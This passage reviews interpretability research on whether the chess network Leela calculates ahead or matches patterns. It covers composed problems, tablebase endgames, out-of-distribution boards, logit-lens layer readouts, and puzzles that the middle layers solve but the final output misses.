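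On the player's own turn, a search takes the maximum over lines, so of all the evidence on several lines, this result comes closest to search. But the same behavior can arise without a maximum, because the probability of winning cannot exceed 100%. For example, suppose the network only adds up evidence, the two routes together give log odds of 6 for a win, and disrupting either route subtracts 4. The probability of a win then falls from 99.8% to 88% after one disruption and to 12% after both. The joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects, even though the network has only added up evidence.

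Measuring the evaluation in log odds would remove this ambiguity, but Jenner did not tell Filan which scale the team used. The team also had no reliable way to find many suitable positions automatically, so the test never became a full experiment. The positions would probably have to come from ordinary games, where the player who is ahead often has more than one way to win.

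## Composed problems and other unfamiliar positions

Lichess puzzles come from real games, so most of them probably resemble positions in Leela's training data. On such puzzles, looking ahead through possible moves and matching against a large stock of patterns can lead to the same choice. The two methods should give different results on positions unlike anything in the training data, where the stored patterns no longer apply but lookahead should work about as well as on common positions of equal difficulty.

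In the comments on his post, Jenner imagined the extreme case of a player whose success depends only on some simple measure of difficulty, such as the depth of the solution or the number of moves to consider at each step. He didn't expect any network to be like this, and added that humans aren't either. For a real network, the useful question is how quickly its play gets worse as positions become less familiar.

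A position that is new to a network can still contain a familiar attack on the king, differing only in a few pawns elsewhere on the board. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the published version of *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained networks to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would evaluate each move. Only 1.33% of their 10,000 test puzzles began from a position in the training data, yet their largest network fully solved 95.4% of the puzzles. They conclude that memorization cannot explain this. That rules out a table of stored positions, but p.b. never claimed that Leela works like one. To separate the two accounts, the test positions also need a new arrangement of the pieces that make the tactic work.

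### Leela on composed problems

p.b. had begun a benchmark of positions with surprising, unintuitive solutions, but put it on hold. For the September 2024 experiment, p.b. turned to composed problems instead. Composers invent these positions by hand, usually so that the solution is hard to guess, and the positions often look unlike those from real games.

p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Many were "fairy chess" problems, which use invented rules. After removing those and checking the other solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 problems in which White moves first and wins, often by checkmate within a stated number of moves.

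In many composed problems, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the difficulty is to mate within the set number of moves. Leela's training does not reward speed, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves, or at most 17 plies.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. A random choice among about 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. But this score does not show how the network found the moves, so p.b. also looked at the value head, which predicts the result of the game. In p.b.'s view, looking ahead gives "very high certainty even for never before seen mating combinations." If the network picks the first move because it has found the mate, it should then also predict a win, which it might not do if it picks the move only because it fits a pattern.

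Longer mates were easier for Leela than shorter ones. A player who calculates would normally find them harder, because each extra move adds possibilities and another chance of a mistake. p.b. suggests that shorter problems have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves to make artistic. If so, Leela's success depends more on how natural the first move looks than on how far away the mate is.

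The same explanation weakens the comparison, though. If shorter problems also have stranger first moves, accuracy could rise with length even in a network that calculates some of the time. Lin and colleagues found that BT4's accuracy falls with length on ordinary Lichess puzzles. p.b. could control for this by comparing short and long problems to whose first moves a weak network gives equally low probabilities.

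The longest problems are still informative. The evidence for lookahead in Leela is good for the fifth ply and weak for the seventh, which is the last ply of a mate in four. So when the network solves a mate in eight, it probably relies on something other than looking ahead to the mate, although it may look ahead through the first part of the line.

On average, the value head put the chance of a win at about 40% on the mates Leela solved and about 30% on those it missed. The 40% hardly changed with the length of the mate, whereas a person would be less sure of a longer line. Since White wins all these problems with correct play, a network that had found the solutions should have given a far higher estimate. p.b. suggests that Leela recognizes tactical motifs that might combine into an attack but doesn't work out whether they do. The ten-point difference may not come from finding solutions,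 because the solved problems may have looked better for White anyway.

An average of 40% could still conceal some problems in which Leela saw the win. Suppose it saw the mate in a share $s$ of the problems it solved and gave those a 95% chance of a win, while giving the rest 30%, as it did when it missed the solution. Then

$$0.95s + 0.30(1-s) = 0.40,$$

and $s$ is about 0.15. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how a minority of calculated solutions could fit the average. p.b. also compared the full distributions and found no large difference between solved and missed problems, which makes a much larger share unlikely.

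Among the problems Leela solved, its value head's average predicted chance of winning fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material, the total value of each side's pieces. A player who has found a forced mate knows it wins even when they are a queen down. Leela still played the winning move in these problems, so whatever favored the move did not lead the value head to predict a win.

### Whether the value head should know

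p.b.'s argument assumes that the value head registers what the policy has found. In the filtered puzzles, Jenner and colleagues found that the same interventions harm both outputs. If the same mechanisms had solved the composed problems, one would expect the value head to respond to them there as well.

But the policy only ranks moves against each other, while the value head estimates how the game will end. Suppose White is a queen down and a sacrifice seems to have a 5% chance of working, while every other move seems hopeless. The policy should strongly prefer the sacrifice, and the value head should still predict a loss. The network could even have calculated part of the line without determining whether the rest works. A low evaluation is therefore good evidence that Leela did not find a certain win, but weaker evidence that it did not look ahead at all.

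*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives examples of the policy and value heads disagreeing in an older Leela network. In one endgame, the policy gave the winning king move 7.28% and a drawing one 7.02%, but the value head rated the position after the drawing move slightly higher. In another, the policy preferred a queen move that only draws, while the value head correctly favored the winning move, scoring the position after it 0.35 and the position after the drawing move 0.007, where 1 is a certain win. Unlike p.b., Haque and colleagues evaluated the positions after the moves, but their examples show that one output can be right when the other is wrong.

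Evaluating positions after a move can also make the value head look much stronger. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used to test Leela's T82 network, the policy alone solved 88.6%. When they instead ran the network on the position after every legal move and played the move with the best evaluation, it solved 95.9%. The value head can evidently identify many winning positions once the first move has been played.

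p.b. asked the value head only about the starting positions. Running it on each later position in a solution would show when it recognizes the win. If it still predicted a loss one ply before mate, it would be hard to argue that the network had understood the line at the start. If its estimate jumped as soon as the first move was on the board, the network might have been close to seeing the win. The jump would not prove lookahead, though, because the later position might simply match a more familiar pattern.

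### Jenner's reply and p.b.'s concession

Jenner largely accepted the results but explained them differently. He guessed that many of the problems are so hard that Leela doesn't really "know what's going on" in them. It may find the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who doesn't see why it works. His team's filter was meant to exclude such cases.

Jenner then predicted that interventions on the network would have smaller effects in p.b.'s problems than in the filtered puzzles, and that the weak network would give the correct first move a non-trivial probability. He also expected Leela to be less confident than on his team's puzzles, which he considered an easy prediction because their filter required at least 50% confidence. Even when Leela chose the right first move, he expected it to often go wrong later in the line. He offered to run the tests if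 p.b. shared the problems, but neither reported any results in the exchange.

The prediction about later moves would be the easiest to check, because p.b. counted a problem as solved when the first move was right. If Leela plays a sacrifice and then misses the follow-up, it probably did not choose the sacrifice by looking ahead to that follow-up. Repeating the patching and ablation experiments would take more work but be more informative, especially in problems where the value head predicts a loss. If the third move's target square mattered there too, Leela would be using information about its later move without evaluating the line as winning.

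p.b. had decided against such a filter, which critics could call biased against the network. This is a fair worry about the share of problems Leela solves, but not about the value head, because that comparison can be restricted to solved problems. If Leela solved a problem that the weak network found very hard, and still did not expect to win, luck would be a much less convincing explanation. The filter would therefore have made p.b.'s test stronger. p.b. also had another set of puzzles, extracted from Lichess games, and hoped to repeat the analysis on it.

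Jenner's explanation also weakens an argument that helped motivate his project. He writes in his post that he had felt "pretty convinced" that a network as good at puzzles as Leela must do something like search. If guessing natural-looking moves solves half of a set of problems designed to be hard to guess, then a high score on hard puzzles is poor evidence of search, and the case for lookahead has to rest on experiments on the network's internals.

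p.b. concedes that the results also fit a mixture of patterns and occasional lookahead, but considers a substantial role for deliberate calculation "ruled out". Jenner objected to that phrase because these problems may be too hard to be good examples of what makes Leela strong. His objection is reasonable. The experiment is good evidence against a procedure that reliably works out forced mates in unfamiliar positions, but it cannot measure how much lookahead contributes in ordinary games.

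### Endgames with known answers

Haque and colleagues had tested Leela on a very different kind of position, endgames with only three or four pieces, including the kings. Databases called tablebases give the result of perfect play from every such position. They tested about 20.7 million positions and counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They used two networks from Leela's T60 series, which is older than the T82 network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

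Without search, the stronger network's policy made 47,586 mistakes, or about 0.23% of the positions. A much weaker network, saved after 60 updates from random play, was wrong in about 10% of them. Adding a tree search of 400 simulations to the stronger network reduced its mistakes to 714.

The researchers sorted queen-against-rook endgame positions by decision depth, roughly the number of plies to checkmate. With search, the engine made mistakes only at greater depths, as one would expect of a player that follows sequences of moves. The raw policy also made mistakes close to mate, and its error rate tended to be higher at depths with fewer positions.

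The error rate rises with rarity rather than distance, which suggests that the policy learned from examples. But the researchers measured rarity by counting positions in the tablebase. Those positions may not be equally rare in Leela's training games, and the researchers left that comparison for future work. The positions at rare depths might also be harder for another reason. Because the policy is right more than 99.7% of the time, the result hints at the cause of its few mistakes but does little to explain its successes.

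### Boards removed from the training data

None of the experiments above controlled which positions the network had seen in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed certain positions from the training data and tested a network on them. Their network was a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to copy Stockfish's choice of move on about 525 million positions. It was not a Leela network, and it learned without playing against itself. It could choose illegal moves, so the researchers could check whether it had learned the rules.

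They removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece. In these positions, one player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. They also tested the network on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Their most extreme boards had two to four white rooks, three to fifteen white knights and the two kings.

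| Positions | Legal moves | First choice matches Stockfish's | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
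| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The network solved puzzles of the kinds removed from its training data almost as well as familiar ones. This generalization is impressive, but either lookahead or patterns could explain it. If White has a third queen that plays no part in a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice still works, and a pattern that concerns only the squares around the black king still applies. A test of the pattern account would need positions where the unusual piece changes the solution, for example by blocking the final check.

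The drops elsewhere are also hard to interpret. Mészáros and colleagues point out that a puzzle usually has one good move, while other positions may have several, so a good choice need not match Stockfish's. The boards with extra pieces also come from later in the game than typical ones. Part of the drop from 56% to about 31% may therefore have causes other than unfamiliarity.

On the boards full of knights and rooks, the network nearly always played legal moves but chose poorly among them. Only 13.8% of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best, about the rate expected from random legal moves on a board with 75 of them. This fits p.b.'s suggestion that a network can have general circuits for how pieces move while its knowledge of good moves depends on familiar patterns. But many moves on these boards probably win, so a move can be good without being among Stockfish's ten best.

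Tests on whole games of Chess960 gave mixed results. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million parameters, had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960, both mainly against other programs. They concluded that the change was too large for their networks to handle. The network of Mészáros and colleagues had nearly the same Lichess rating in both, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, but against very different opponents. Its opponents were people in 14% of its fast standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and the average opponent's rating was 1572 in the standard games and 2041 in Chess960.

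The team's tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish are a fairer comparison, because the opponents were the same in both forms of chess. The network scored 61% of the possible points in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Its rating relative to each of its five opponents fell by 224 to 253 points. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled start hurts them too, whereas Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both forms.

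The drop is therefore evidence that the network depends on familiar positions more than a search engine does. But it is measured over whole games, including quiet play that may not involve the kind of lookahead found in Leela. Playing both forms of the game equally well would not settle the question either, because the network might have learned to look ahead or might have learned patterns broad enough to still apply after the starting position is shuffled.

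### Changing the task

Fine-tuning a network, or training it further on a new task, could show what it can reuse. p.b. proposed using helpmates for this, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king checkmated. Nearly everything Leela has learned about good replies is wrong in a helpmate, but the pieces move as before and checkmate looks the same. If the network has learned a general procedure for following moves, it should adapt much faster than if it relies on patterns that are useless in the new task.

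Jenner expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but mostly because of things closer to pattern recognition than to search. Both sides therefore predict some advantage, but neither has said how large it would have to be to count as evidence of a procedure. p.b. admits the result would probably be hard to interpret. Neither side reported running the experiment.

A more informative comparison might fine-tune two copies of Leela on helpmates, one with L12H12 and the relevant piece movement heads disabled. The damaged copy should learn more slowly if these components carry out a reusable procedure, but it might learn almost as quickly as the intact copy if they only complete familiar attacks. The experiment would also need a control with other heads disabled, because the piece movement heads would help with almost any chess task.

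Changing the rules would make the old patterns even less useful. A lookahead procedure could keep its method of following moves and learn only how to judge the positions they lead to, while a pattern recognizer would have to relearn which arrangements lead to success. The closest existing experiment is on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White tries to checkmate Black, and Black wins by capturing every white piece.

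Mészáros and colleagues had their network play the chess variant Horde without retraining it. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against five versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports Horde. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. It did better as Black even though Black's aim in Horde was new to it, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too.

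This failure is weak evidence about whether the network looks ahead. The network had no information that the aim had changed, so even a perfect search for checkmate would have pursued the wrong goal as Black. To test the two accounts, researchers would have to give the network limited training under the new rules and measure how quickly it adapts.

### Controlling what the network learns

p.b. thinks a clear proof that Leela does not calculate would need either much better interpretability methods or control over the training data. A thought experiment in the comments on Jenner's post shows what such control might look like. Suppose a network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate. The developers pick one tactical motif and remove it from the examples for predicting checkmate, but leave it in the examples for choosing moves.

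The trained network would still play the winning moves. If it can follow those moves and assess the final position, it should also predict the mate, even though no training example linked this motif to a mate. If it relies on patterns, p.b. expects it to predict the mate rarely or never. p.b. later approximated this test by using Leela's policy and value heads on the composed problems, but could not remove anything from the training data.

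Jenner's prediction depends on how broad the motif is. For a narrow motif, he expects the network to predict the mate correctly anyway. For one as broad as every mate along the back row, he is much less sure, though he still finds success plausible when both outputs are simple additions to the same shared network. The more computation the two outputs do separately, the less he expects the knowledge to transfer.

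The shared layers also complicate the experiment. p.b. would count the network predicting the mate as lookahead, but the prediction could also draw on features the network developed for choosing moves. Removing the motif from both sets of examples would avoid this, since p.b. expects a recognizer to miss the tactic altogether then. The developers would also have to remove close relatives of the motif, or the network might generalize from those.

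None of these sources reports running this experiment on Leela. It may now be feasible on a smaller scale, because Ruoss and colleagues released their training positions, and Mészáros and colleagues filtered that collection and trained their 270-million-parameter network on four graphics processors. But they removed positions by counting pieces, and a tactical motif would be harder to identify automatically. The experiment would also test a network trained to imitate Stockfish, and Leela might have learned something different from self-play.

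### Writing in a future move

Jenner told Filan that he would like to see the missing steering result, in which vectors from a probe make the network choose a different move. In the knight sacrifice, researchers might erase the representation of a rook landing on h4 and insert another plausible third move. If Leela uses the third move to choose its first, it should switch to a first move that prepares the new line. If the probe only detects a by-product of recognizing the sacrifice, the change should have no effect or just make the network play worse.

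Cruz came close to steering Leela in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, where damaging the squares of one line often made the network switch to another. But after such damage, the network can fall back on a move it already rated highly. Steering would be more demanding, because the researchers would choose the future move and predict the resulting first move in advance.

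A successful switch would connect the probe results to the interventions by showing that the network uses the same information the probe reads. The switch could still come from pattern recognition, though. A recognizer might use a mark for "rook to h4" to pick out a stored sequence, so a different mark would pick out a different sequence and its first move. The researchers could make the test harder by writing in a third move that belongs to no common tactic. A network with a flexible procedure might still find a first move to prepare it, while a recognizer would have no stored sequence to complete.

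## Puzzles the network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong

Leela solves every puzzle in the filtered set, so the 2024 experiments could not show whether lookahead determines its move. The network might also look ahead in puzzles it fails, but still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles where this seems to happen. In the first version of their study, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), they asked whether networks reach their answers by gradual refinement. In the current version, they conclude that Leela can work out a winning tactic in its middle layers and then abandon it.

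### Reading a move out of each layer

Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a method first used on language models, to get a move from a layer before the last. The method passes a middle layer's vectors to the network's last step, which turns them into move probabilities.

Leela complicates this because every layer rescales the vectors after adding its own contributions. Layer $\ell$ computes

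$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\alpha h'_\ell + F_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the output of the attention heads, $F_\ell$ is the output of a small subnetwork that works on each square separately, $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34, and Norm does the rescaling. To read layer $k$, Sandmann and colleagues set $A$ and $F$ to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. The result approximates what the network would play if its later layers added nothing. Other versions of the method train a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to study.

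They then had the layers play each other, 400 games per pairing. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the next to last.

| Move read from | Elo rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against the weaker one. Strength hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 10, then rises by almost 1,200 points over the last four layers. The ratings only compare these players with each other, but a bot playing layer 10's moves on Lichess was also weak, with ratings of 860 to 1124 depending on the time limit.

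Leela chooses its move only after its final layer, so the top move at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, isn't a decision the network has made. Nothing in its training required the last step to give meaningful results on that layer's vectors.

### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks first in some middle layer but not in the final output. They kept the original filter's other conditions, including that the weak network misses the first move and that the reply is nearly forced. Their limits match the version in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, not the one Jenner and colleagues published. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% when that move was due. The filter found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves.

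In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, meaning that the solver's material balance drops below its starting value at some point, and ends in mate in 45.6%. The network chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles.

In one example, Black can mate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check, and every other move loses. The capture ranks first from layer 0, and its probability reaches 88.3% at layer 12. It then drops to 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, which ranks retreating the queen to c8 higher.

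Other cases are much closer. In another mate in two, the final output gives the winning queen sacrifice 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%. The network often drops the correct move before the last layer, since that move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The last layer also corrects more puzzles than it spoils, so it does not simply suppress good tactics. In the solved set, layer 13 ranks a wrong move first in 23.3% of the puzzles, about 5,500, and the last layer corrects them. In the forgotten set, it spoils about 3,800.

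Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks too, but ran their interventions only on T82.

### Lookahead in puzzles the network fails

The researchers repeated the three analyses from 2024 on the forgotten puzzles. For patching, they had to change how they chose altered positions, because the correct move often has a low probability even before the alteration. They required an alteration to lower the move's log odds by at least 1, rather than push its probability below 10%.

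The third move's target square again stood out in the middle and late layers, and its effect faded after layer 11. The researchers count lookahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square does more harm than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 usable puzzles, 85.9% meet this test. The test is generous because most squares have little to do with any given tactic.

In over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing head L12H12's weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. The result was similar in the original set. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this one weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the f1 example, zeroing it cut the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

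The probe found the third move's target square in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Jenner and colleagues reported 92%. A probe on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions rather than from weaker lookahead.

Leela therefore holds much the same information about the winning line in these failures as in its successes. But these failures are not typical, because the researchers chose puzzles where the correct move had already ranked first in some layer. In puzzles that no layer solves, the network might represent a different line or none.

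### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think that the late layers override the solution because they prefer safe moves. To measure such preferences, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which score features such as king safety and threats. For a term $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they computed

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

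where $s$ is the position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives the move. The sum is the change in $c$ to expect from a move drawn from that layer's probabilities.

On 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put more weight on keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

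To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers steered the network. They calculated which direction in a layer's vectors most increases the preference for a given term, averaged it over game positions, and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. The best setting changed layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, this kind of steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose its strength. With the fixed version of the setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The setting also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that overlapped with the general set. Random directions helped much less.

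Steering at layer 2 worked nearly as well. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. This supports the idea of an override, since steering seems to have weakened the later layers' suppression of the correct move more than it improved the earlier solution.

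When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training would therefore have rewarded that move if these positions had come up, so the training target does not explain the errors. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the late layers have a preference for caution that suits most training positions but is wrong in a few.

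The steering setting that recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which complicates this conclusion. Together with the totals, these rates imply that the general set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solves, so nearly half of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no earlier solution to recover. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles in general because their solutions are often sacrifices. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is consistent with later layers overriding a correct solution, but a move that ranked first in an earlier layer may also be closer to ranking first in the final output.

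Steering might also work just by making captures and checks more attractive. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that distinguish them better also tend to steer better, but three of the four safety terms worked better than that relationship predicts. Caution about threats therefore seems to matter beyond a general bias against forcing moves. The researchers do not know how the network implements this caution, and Stockfish's terms are only a proxy for whatever the network represents.

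### Whether the network saw that it was winning

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. argued that a network that has found a forced win should also predict one. But on the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on the solved puzzles. After the solution's first move is played, the average for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the f1 example, the win probability rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

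Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value head learns from Leela's own games, so it should estimate how well Leela will do given the moves it is likely to play. If $V(s)$ is the chance of winning from position $s$, then

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s_m),$$

where $V(s_m)$ is the same player's chance of winning after move $m$. Filling in the right side with the network's own outputs gives 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The network plays the solution only 16.9% of the time on average, and that alone accounts for 12.8 of the 23 points.

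So the value head's estimate is low because the network will probably not play the winning move. The two outputs would agree in this way whether the late layers had overridden a solution or the network had never found one. Both outputs are computed from the final vectors, so applying the value head to the middle layers would be more informative. A network that had found a forced mate by layer 12 might predict a win there and a lower chance of winning in later layers.

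The solved puzzles also weaken p.b.'s argument from the 40% average on composed problems. Their average is only 63.0%, even though Leela solves them and they provide the strongest evidence for lookahead. The comparison is rough, because in many of those puzzles the solution wins material rather than forcing mate, but it suggests that p.b. should not have expected near certainty.

### Solutions or lucky guesses

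A skeptic could say that the middle layers never solved these puzzles. On this view, their play is weak and favors captures and checks. Almost every solution begins with a capture or check, so the middle layers would sometimes produce the right move by chance, and the late layers would only be overriding a lucky guess.

The f1 example gives this reading some support. The winning capture is already the top-ranked move at layer 0, long before L12H12 could have carried any information about the third move. At that point the queen's four possible captures together have 98% of the probability and the right one has 46%, which looks like a general bias toward captures.

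One of the solved puzzles shows the same taste going wrong. It is a knight sacrifice followed by mate with a rook, much like the running example with the colors reversed. At layers 9 and 10, the top move is a queen check that simply loses the queen. The late layers discard this bad sacrifice, just as they discard the good ones in the forgotten puzzles. (At layer 12, the top move is briefly the rook move that will give mate on the third ply. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the layer likes the rook's pressure on the h-column, but the readout may also be picking up the future move itself.)

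The definition of a forgotten puzzle also allows several chances for the right move to appear, one at each middle layer. Suppose, for illustration, that the right move is one of six captures and checks, and that three of the six rank first in at least one middle layer. If those three were chosen at random, they would include the right move half the time. A correct move in some layer is therefore not much evidence by itself.

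The best evidence against lucky guesses comes from zeroing one attention weight in head L12H12 and then reading the network's preferred move at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues did this in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had shown lookahead and the correct move still ranked first at that layer. After they zeroed the weight from the third move's target square to the first's, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had this effect in 9.8%, and zeroing only the largest of those did in 5.8%. When the researchers zeroed both the original weight and the matching one in L13H3, the share rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a comparable control.

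A layer that picked captures and checks regardless of what follows would not depend on the third move's square in this way. The f1 example also fits, because later layers separated the right move from the wrong captures, whatever had ranked it first at layer 0. Between layers 11 and 12, where L12H12 acts, the winning capture rises from 60% to 88% and its main rival, another queen capture, falls from 23% to 3%.

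It is less clear how many forgotten puzzles this covers. If we drop the requirement that patching shows lookahead, 3,781 puzzles have the correct move on top at layer 13. Zeroing both weights dislodges it in 32.2% of these, compared with 8.4% for the control. The 32.2% amounts to about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the forgotten set. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rates as lower bounds, because the information can also reach the first move's square by other paths. That is fair, but the test doesn't apply to more than half of the forgotten puzzles, because the correct move has already lost its lead by layer 13. In some of those, the middle layers may well have arrived at the correct move by a lucky guess.

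The altered positions from the patching experiment could help settle this. If a middle layer ranks a move first only because it is a capture, it should often still do so after a small change has spoiled the solution. If the ranking depends on the later moves, the layer should tend to rank a different move first.

That test would not rule out a subtler form of pattern completion. p.b.'s recognizer learns conditions about where pieces can go later, so it too would depend on the third move's square. It could match a sacrifice pattern in the middle layers and then discount it because sacrifices of that kind usually fail. Sandmann and colleagues refer to "algorithmically computed solutions", but their evidence for the algorithm comes from the same kinds of experiment used in 2024, which cannot rule out this subtler pattern completion.

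### What follows for other positions

Whichever mechanism is at work, evidence that Leela represents a winning line does not show that the network will play that line, even when it is a mate in two. The network ends up with a wrong move in 27% of the puzzles in the forgotten and solved sets combined. To extend the lookahead result to a new kind of position, researchers would therefore have to show both that the network looks ahead there and that it bases its move on that lookahead.

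When Leela misses a win in a composed problem or an endgame, the network might lack information about the winning line, or its late layers might have overridden that information. Tests that measure only the final move cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The full engine solves most of the forgotten puzzles because its search evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which the value head usually scores as winning. The engine plays the correct move in 53.7% of these puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with a budget of 2,048.

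The puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong are still forcing tactics with a single winning line, so they give no direct evidence about quiet positions. Sandmann and colleagues also read the network's move preferences layer by layer in 10,000 ordinary positions from computer games. The probability of the move it finally prefers starts near zero and climbs fastest from about layer 12, over roughly the same layers in which the preference for safe play grows. Much of the move choice is therefore clearly made in the late layers in ordinary positions too. But the researchers looked for future moves only in puzzles, so it is unknown whether the network computes any lookahead in quiet positions that its late layers could use or override.
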